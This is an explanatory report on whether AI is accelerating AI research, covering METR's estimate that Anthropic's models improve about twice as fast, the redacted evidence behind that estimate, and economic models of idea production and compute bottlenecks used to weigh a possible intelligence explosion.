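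Better algorithms in turn require both research labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so that

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experimental compute).

If experimental compute stays on its earlier trend, tripling the speed of progress takes nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the labour gain has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra roughly estimates that labour at Anthropic is now about ten times as productive, as if each researcher did ten days' work in one. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams waste effort.

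Cotra notes that this agrees surprisingly well with the staff's informal figure of about twelvefold. The staff's figure is therefore compatible with a doubling of overall progress, but the agreement doesn't strongly confirm either number, because the calculation uses an assumed formula and the staff gave only impressions. If compute mattered more than labour in finding better algorithms, the same doubling would require an even larger gain in labour.

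### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct measurement of the pace of progress comes from an outside group, METR. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and how much of the change was due to AI. METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

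Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had offered one team member a job, which they declined, and a colleague without that conflict of interest checked that member's work.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

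Other reasonable ways of doing METR's analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the confidence interval. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the estimate may have fallen because the usual scores understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were and so exaggerated the later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

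METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. METR thinks other causes were more important when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Most of AI's effect therefore came from its work with people.

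Readers can't check this attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, other intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said that publishing it could help competitors. METR could state its main conclusions, but it warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

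### Other explanations for the faster pace

A company can also improve its models faster by spending more on training. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster. METR compared the improvement with Anthropic's internal records of training compute and is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. Outsiders would struggle to repeat this check. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post from the spring of 2026, reports finding no reliable compute figures for Anthropic's recent models.

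That post considered whether Mythos Preview was only a one-time jump. The model belonged to a new tier, larger than the Opus models, so later progress might return to a slower pace. Anthropic's figures from April showed the slope of its index rising by a factor of either 1.86 or 4.28, depending on the date chosen for the break. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the old trend line, while Mythos Preview had been almost six points above it. With the longer record available in November, dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fitted METR's graph well. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, but part of the 1.9 could still come from one.

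New training methods are a more serious alternative to AI assistance as an explanation for the acceleration. Epoch AI found that, on three of four public measures, reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models, on top of a one-off jump, while the fourth measure showed no acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that a pseudonymous researcher began in 2024, breaks the public data down by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents with that because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

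METR partly agrees with this, since it also thinks that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. The disagreement is about what kept the pace high afterwards. OpenAI's faster growth continued for some time after 2024 without help from good agents, so continued fast growth at Anthropic is weak evidence that AI was the cause. METR saw additional evidence that might settle the question, but the public has to rely on METR's account of that evidence.

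Training compute is also only part of a company's compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. The argument uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45.

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain in software progress. Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by this figure gives AI a share of about 44 per cent, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half.

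However, an incentive to buy chips doesn't show that companies bought them. If AI made labour ten times as productive, experimental compute would have to grow tenfold to keep up, which is hard to do in a year. The right figure could therefore lie between 44 and 80 per cent. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

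### Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

Anthropic has made a doubling of progress a formal warning sign. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, defines "dramatically accelerated progress" by two conditions in the version of July 2026. Cotra summarises them:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
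2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a speed-up from AI that was significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a fuller version, which METR read but the public did not, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

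METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic states in a later filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it.

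No available measurement is precise enough to settle this. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the value could be below or above two, and the comparison depends on the earlier period chosen. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, the ratio exaggerates the change. A single index can also miss gains in the ability to do research. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an internal model gained only 1.5 points on AECI, about a month's progress, but improved much more on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

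### Public discoveries

If AI is speeding up research, publicly recorded discoveries should also be appearing faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for changes in the rate of discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms up to August 2026. It counts all discoveries, whether or not AI was involved, so it doesn't rely on people to report their use of AI.

The clearest acceleration was in finding security flaws in software:

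| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026, up to | Of these, marked as AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

Few of the extra flaws found in Firefox and Microsoft products are credited to AI. People may have used AI without saying so, or may have searched harder because they feared attackers who had it. The increase was smaller for severe flaws, and much smaller for flaws that attackers exploited. The security company Vulncheck recorded 45 per cent more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 per cent more exploited flaws. Attackers often take months to exploit a flaw, so the 10 per cent figure may still rise.

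METR found that mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more advances. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined arXiv papers up to June and found no increase in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper. Authors did produce more on average, mostly because teams had grown. METR also searched established lists of open problems and found three that people had solved with AI between January and August 2026, which it considered weak evidence of acceleration.

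METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the field most relevant to AI research. It tracked seven records, including the NanoGPT speedrun, the chess program Stockfish and software for scheduling and planning problems. AI had contributed to two of them. In the NanoGPT speedrun, it made five of the recorded improvements, which together were a fairly small share of the total. Stockfish kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year from better software, with no gain credited to AI.

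METR called this a puzzle, because AI systems had set several individual records and companies had announced savings from AI-made algorithms. Companies have good reasons to keep better training methods secret, and Anthropic limited how much the public version of Fable 5 would help with developing leading AI models. People had also spent a lot of money using AI to find security flaws, and may have spent much less on these contests. The public record is therefore consistent with a doubling inside Anthropic, but it shows that good research agents don't immediately speed up every kind of optimisation, even when a program can easily check the results.

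### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

METR compared the rate of progress before October 2025 with the rate after it. A one-time, lasting doubling of a company's pace could produce the same result as the early stages of an intelligence explosion. The comparison also cannot show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic was adding staff and chips throughout the period. Cotra's extrapolation from these data to superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration compounds.

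The data still provide some evidence about parts of the loop. Davidson argues that a moderate rise in the models' scores led to a large rise in effective research labour, so the link from better AI to more research labour is stronger than he had thought. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration need another explanation for it. If it came from reinforcement learning, for example, improvements were easier to find than expected, which suggests a stronger link from research effort to better AI. That would strengthen the case for the loop only if researchers keep finding such methods.

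Davidson also infers that a shortage of compute holds research back less severely than some economists have supposed, because AI labour doubled the pace of research before compute became a bottleneck. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, and that some of the best algorithms may work only in larger training runs, so researchers with a fixed stock of chips would never discover them.

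The inference about compute is weaker if Tadepalli is right. If Anthropic gave its researchers much more experimental compute as AI made them faster, the doubling came from more labour and more compute together, so it is little evidence of what more labour would achieve alone. A software-driven intelligence explosion requires progress to accelerate while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, and no AI company has yet tried doing research under that condition.

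## The economists' model of innovation, applied to AI research

Without a direct test, researchers have to calculate whether progress would keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips. Many use a model economists built to explain why living standards rise. Its core is the idea production function, an equation that relates the rate of discovery to research effort and to past discoveries.

### Two views of past discoveries

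Ideas differ from most goods because any number of people can use the same idea at once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but the program has to be written only once. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and its growth depends on how fast researchers add to that stock.

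The economist Paul Romer published a model of this process in 1990 and later received a Nobel Prize for it. In his model, each researcher adds a fixed percentage to the stock of ideas every year, so research productivity rises in proportion to the stock. A constant number of researchers produces exponential growth forever, and doubling that number doubles the growth rate.

Jones (1995) compared this prediction with the historical record. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. If Romer's assumption were right, productivity should have been growing about five times as fast by then. Instead, productivity growth showed no upward trend. Jones found the same mismatch in France, Germany and Japan.

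A companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995), modifies Romer's model to fit this evidence. In Jones's version, past discoveries can help research by providing tools and knowledge, or hinder it because researchers find the easy ideas first. Jones assumes only that they help less than Romer supposed. Jones (1998) points out in *Growth* that Romer's result requires the size of this effect to take one exact value from a wide range of possible ones.

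### The equation

Applied to AI, the idea production function is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. E is effective research labour, the combined work of people and AI systems. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number makes progress only 1.74 times as fast, for example because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

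The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly percentage improvements get harder to find. With the same researchers, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β:

- If β is 0, the growth rate never falls, which is Romer's assumption.
- If β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries help researchers make larger absolute gains, but the percentage gains shrink.
- If β is 1, researchers add the same absolute amount every year, so each doubling of A halves the growth rate.
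- If β is above 1, even the absolute gains shrink.

### Why steady progress needs more and more researchers

Suppose β is 1, the research staff stays the same size, and the first doubling of A takes a year. The second doubling then takes two years and the third takes four. To keep the growth rate constant, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means that

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

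The number of transistors on a computer chip, for example, doubled about twenty times between 1971 and 2010, while the research effort behind those improvements rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. If λ is 1, β is therefore about 0.2, the value that Jones gives. Each doubling of the transistor count took about 15 per cent more research effort than the one before. For the US economy as a whole, Jones puts β at about 3, so each doubling of productivity takes eight times as much research effort as the one before.

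In this model, long-run growth depends on growth in the number of researchers, and so ultimately on population growth. Better education can't replace population growth. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive, giving everyone 20 years of schooling raises researchers' productivity, but it doesn't keep rising after that.

A single large gain in research labour also raises the growth rate only temporarily. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and AI makes a company's researchers ten times as productive, as Cotra roughly estimates for Anthropic. Progress is ten times faster at first, if compute does not hold it back. As A rises, further improvements get harder to find, and the growth rate falls back towards its old level, leaving A ten times as high as it would otherwise have been. Lasting acceleration requires the growth rate of research labour to keep rising.

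### What full automation changes

Better technology does not directly produce more human researchers. Once AI systems do all the research, however, better AI does increase the research workforce. Chan and colleagues express this as

E = kA

where k is a constant. They justify it in two ways, depending on what A measures. If A measures how efficiently a finished AI system runs, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If A measures how efficiently a company trains its systems, doubling A gives the company a more capable system but not more copies of it. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that greater ability is worth a proportionate number of extra researchers, which they call potentially questionable.

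Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A, and writing c for the constant k^λ, gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now has two opposing effects. It doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it leaves harder problems, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if

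r = λ/β > 1.

This ratio, the returns to research effort, also linked growth in A to growth in researchers above, so one doubling of research effort yields r doublings of technology. In an automated loop, these provide r further doublings of research labour. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, A still rises without limit in the equation, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

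In these terms, Solomonoff's 1985 calculation set β at 0, which made infinite growth certain.

### The worked example

Chan and colleagues base their example of a tenfold speed-up on λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research. The returns to research effort, r, are then about 1.39. The calculation has four steps:

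1. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.
2. A tenfold growth rate requires log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast better software currently doubles the efficiency of training.
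4. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

If instead λ is 0.8 and β is 1, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, and nine doublings take more than six years. The table compares these two cases with steady exponential growth, with all three starting at the same pace.

| λ and β | r | First three doublings (months) | Ninth doubling (months) | All nine (months) | Pace after nine doublings |
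|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 and 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 | 0.5 | About 17 | 11 times today's |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5 | About 41 | Same as today's |
| 0.8 and 1 | 0.8 | 4.5, 5.2, 5.9 | 13.6 | About 75 | Under a third of today's |

A rises 512-fold in every row, so the whole difference comes from two exponents, neither of which looks extreme. Still, a λ of 1.40 is surprising, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should push λ below 1. Part of the reason may be that compute grew over the same years, so the estimated effect of adding researchers includes the effect of added compute.

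In the first row, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, solve a simpler equation of the same form and show that its solution also reaches infinity in a finite time. In the notation used here, that time is 1/[(λ − β) × the starting growth rate], so halving the starting growth rate doubles it.

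The formula must fail before that date. About six weeks after the ninth doubling, A would have doubled nine more times, and the next doubling would take about a day. Chan and colleagues note that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. The formula may fail much earlier, because training a leading model can take three months or more, which is longer than the third doubling would take. Companies could partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, or by using the efficiency gains to shorten training runs.

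### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats the stock of chips as fixed and ignores any shortage of compute or data. If growing compute produced part of the measured λ, the true value for labour alone is lower. With β at 1.01, the acceleration disappears once λ falls from 1.40 to 1.01, so there is limited room for error.

The equation E = kA also describes research in which people do none of the tasks. Aghion and colleagues examine the case where people still do some tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, which makes human researchers a bottleneck. If β is above 0, automating a larger, fixed share of the tasks then raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

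They also consider automation that never finishes. Suppose AI takes over half of the remaining tasks every year. The same number of people then work on half as many tasks, so the number of people per task doubles each year. Effective research labour grows exponentially without any new staff, and so does technology. Growth is faster than it would be without AI, but the growth rate does not keep rising, unlike in the first row of the table.

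The third assumption is that doubling efficiency (A) is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. With the values Chan and colleagues use, progress still speeds up if doubling A is equivalent to having only 1.65 times as many researchers. Below that threshold, progress slows down even though r is 1.39.

The example also starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in speed when a company that employs thousands of researchers can suddenly run millions of AI ones. Even if r is below 1 and the acceleration isn't self-sustaining, a large enough jump could compress years of progress into months before it faded. In the bottom row of the table, about 18 times as much research labour would make progress ten times faster at the start. Nine doublings would then take seven and a half months, compared with more than three years at today's pace.

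Finally, the calculation keeps λ and β constant while A rises 512-fold. Economists have tested equations like this one against growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than in the example. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will reach computational and physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

### From Good's argument to a measurement

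In the model's terms, I. J. Good argued that machines could supply E but assumed that r would be above 1.

Thorstad's point that researchers make the easiest discoveries first means that β is positive. A positive β alone doesn't rule out an explosion, because r is still above 1 if λ is larger than β.

In principle, researchers can estimate r from historical data. When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if algorithmic efficiency doubled every year while research effort doubled every 18 months, r would be 1.5.

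For a loop in which AI has not taken over everything, Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition. Progress speeds up by itself if

r × a × b > 1

where a is the percentage increase in research effort from a 1 per cent increase in AI capabilities, and b is the percentage increase in AI capabilities from a 1 per cent increase in algorithmic efficiency. The assumption that E = kA makes a × b equal to 1. If a × b is only 0.5, r has to be above 2. Cunningham and colleagues consider a the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on how AI capabilities turn into real research. It can also rise over time, so a loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration today could become strong enough later.

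The historical measurements come from research done by people, a limitation that better data would not remove. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why discoveries get harder. The first is that the easy ideas are gone, which would slow AI researchers too. The second is that people must learn more and more before they can contribute anything new. An AI system that can absorb much more of what is known may not have this second problem. If so, β would be lower for AI researchers than it was for human researchers, and r would be higher.

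### Whether one number can stand for intelligence

In the model, A stands for all progress in AI software. Chan and colleagues say A should cover both efficiency (doing the same tasks with less compute) and capability (doing tasks that earlier systems could not). They call it frustrating that nobody knows how to weigh one against the other.

An efficiency gain adds researchers only if the system can already do research. A, measured by the training compute needed to match GPT-2, has risen 700-fold since 2019, but 700 copies of GPT-2 could not do the work of one AI researcher. Existing estimates of r also mostly measure the efficiency of training rather than the efficiency of running finished systems, and Chan and colleagues do not know whether the returns to research effort are similar for both.

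The error could go in either direction. Even very many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, a gain in capability could be worth much more than a proportionate number of extra researchers, and the loop would be stronger than the formula implies. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful elsewhere. AI could keep getting better at making training efficient without improving as quickly at other work. In that case A would accelerate, but many people would hesitate to call the result an intelligence explosion.

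A is also a combination of many separate improvements. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that depends on two algorithms, each using half of the total compute, where AI can improve only one. Even if AI cuts that algorithm's compute use to almost nothing, the other still uses half of the original total, so overall efficiency can at most double. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

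Progress in such a system would come in spurts. While AI was improving the easier algorithm, measured A would rise quickly and could satisfy the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The acceleration would then end unless AI had also learned to improve the harder algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with the basic design of a network. An estimate of r based on the first kind of work could therefore be too high for the second.

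## What past research shows about diminishing returns and scarce compute

Researchers estimate r, the returns to research effort, by comparing how fast progress and research effort have grown. The estimates for AI rely on rough data about both, and they fall on both sides of 1, the level above which progress speeds up once AI research is fully automated. They also come from years in which companies kept adding chips, so they don't show whether more researchers would help much without more chips for experiments.

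### Falling productivity in older industries

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared progress with research effort in fields such as computer chips, farming and medicine. They divided each field's growth rate by the amount of research behind it, and found that this ratio, called research productivity, was falling sharply in every field they studied. For the US economy as a whole, it halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double that often to keep the economy growing at the same rate.

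Research productivity can fall even when r is above 1. With λ at 1, Jones's values of β give an r of about 5 for computer chips and about a third for the whole economy, and research productivity fell in both. An automated loop with the chip industry's returns would accelerate, while one with the whole economy's returns would slow down.

Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and his co-authors measured effort by research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. A software-driven loop adds only labour, so its r would be lower. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold, but Chan and colleagues think a fully automated AI workforce could grow that much in months or years.

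### Estimates for AI software

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed ways of measuring the returns to software research, r, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Whitfill and Wu (2025) report in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that this survey found r could be above 1, but that the evidence was imperfect and differed between fields. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* that once AI does the research, better software alone could plausibly make progress faster and faster. Both findings concern an automated workforce. Cunningham and colleagues note that the same studies suggest progress would not accelerate with a fixed human staff.

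Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ho and Whitfill measured progress by training efficiency, and effort by the number of papers published in each subfield. They had only one average rate of progress for each subfield, which is too little to determine λ and β separately, so they began with a wide range of possible values and gave more weight to the combinations that fitted the data.

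Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90 per cent intervals are 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. The last two include values well below 1. All three results depend on the equation being right and on papers being a fair measure of effort.

Ho and Whitfill doubt the second assumption. Language models use "residual connections", which pass information past some layers of a network. That idea owes much to computer vision, but the count for language models leaves out computer vision papers. Adding them all would include many that have nothing to do with language. Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of authors, which has the same problem.

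Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure of effort based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025:

r = growth of A / (0.67 × growth of compute + 0.33 × growth of staff)

The weights are based on a guess that compute took about two-thirds of OpenAI's research budget. The estimated continuous yearly growth rates are 1.1 for A (a tripling every year), 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. These figures give an r of about 0.96, half the estimate from papers. This method leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the growth rate of research effort and raise r.

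Progress is just as hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort at leading companies and A have both tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. But they also list several other estimates of how fast A grows, and the table shows the resulting r for each if effort triples every year. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

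| Yearly growth of A | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pre-training of small models | 0.4 |
| 3-fold | Pre-training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

The choice of estimate alone can therefore determine whether the loop fades or accelerates strongly. The highest estimate of r may also be too high, because effort has probably grown faster than threefold since companies began to use coding agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

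Estimates of r might be higher still if they measured the efficiency of running models. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips explain part of that fall, and nobody has separated their effect from other causes well enough to calculate r from the price data.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

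The most serious problem is that progress in algorithms and growth in compute happened together. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this gain.

Researchers took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements had each reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for improvements they could not test, such as better data, the researchers could explain a gain of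 less than 100-fold on small models.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the network design it replaced, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute of leading models in 2023 gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain they reconstruct. That total is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, which would make r about 0.7 if effort tripled each year.

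The calculation extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest models had fewer than 30 million adjustable numbers. The estimate for 2023 also depends heavily on how steeply the LSTM improves with size, and the study ends before reasoning models arrived. But the experiments themselves showed the main finding, that the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

The measured growth of A depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all use the same design, a transformer that activates only part of its network for each word. The models become 63 per cent more efficient each year compared with an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that comparison the yearly gain is zero. Since the design never changes, the 63 per cent gain comes from scale alone. Some of the progress credited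 to research therefore comes from buying chips, and r for a fixed stock of chips is probably lower than the historical estimates.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual measure of A is wrong for this reason, but they offer another explanation for the pattern. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that work well at large scale. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university labs already do to some extent. The record can't show how many such algorithms exist, because the companies with the most researchers had little reason to search for them.

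### Naam's case for a weak loop

Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and science-fiction writer who is usually an optimist, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that diminishing returns are strong enough to prevent runaway self-improvement. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He still expects very rapid progress and warns that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

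Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test that supports part of this. Agents tried to make the NanoGPT training run faster. Contributors' own accounts suggest that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' first improvements cost less per 1 per cent, but their progress almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, and newer models may keep making progress for longer.

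In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, Naam extends the argument to large numbers of AI systems working in parallel. He finds that adding agents solves many problems faster, but on harder problems the gains shrink quickly and may stop. If so, λ falls as the workforce grows, and running millions of copies would add much less than the usual equation implies. However, his evidence comes from copies of today's models, and recursive self-improvement would also replace those models with better ones.

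How steep diminishing returns look depends on how capability is measured. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in effective training compute (compute multiplied by A). Each further 15 points therefore takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, which looks like severely diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues instead define capability as the exponential of the index. On that scale, the same tenfold increase looks like an explosion, because it makes a model about three million times as capable.

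Neither graph shows how much research a model can do. The scale of the index, which measures an intermediate step, doesn't affect the loop, because the loop depends on how much each increase in A adds to research effort. We can therefore infer little about the loop from evidence that raising test scores takes exponentially more compute until somebody measures how much more research a model can do with each additional point.

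Naam draws on the model of Cunningham and colleagues. Their rough figures put the loop at a little over half the strength it needs. They assume that AI made Anthropic's research four times as productive between early 2025 and the spring of 2026, though they consider this figure too high. With their other values unchanged, Naam's estimate would mean that AI had made it only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Ajeya Cotra's later figures for Anthropic imply roughly a tripling of algorithmic progress, well above that range. In September, Naam wrote that he saw no signs of acceleration. Two months later, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This evidence weakens Naam's estimate more than it weakens his reasons for expecting diminishing returns.

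### A formula for scarce compute

A shortage of compute for experiments could hold research back even if good ideas remained plentiful. Economists describe such a case with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), stays constant. If compute and labour have equal weight, and both are measured as multiples of their starting amounts, then

research effort = [½ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

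When σ is 0.5, this is the pizzeria's formula with compute in place of ovens. When σ is 1, it becomes the square root of labour times compute, the formula Cotra used for Anthropic.

Suppose a company multiplies its research labour by 100 and keeps the same chips. With σ at 0.5, the exponent inside the brackets is −1, and research effort becomes 1/(½ + ½ × 1/100), or 1.98 times what it was. With σ at 2, the exponent is ½, and research effort becomes (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30 times what it was. Other increases in labour give the following multiples:

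| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

The second row matches an example in Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He calculates that, with this elasticity, even an unlimited number of vastly superhuman AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

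That limit rules out infinite growth but not an intelligence explosion. In this row, research effort becomes ten times as large with about 800 times as much labour. Chan and colleagues think a company could run millions of AI researchers, which might supply that much labour. The faster progress would not last. If λ and β are both 1 and research effort stays at 32 times its old level, progress falls back to its original pace after A has doubled five times.

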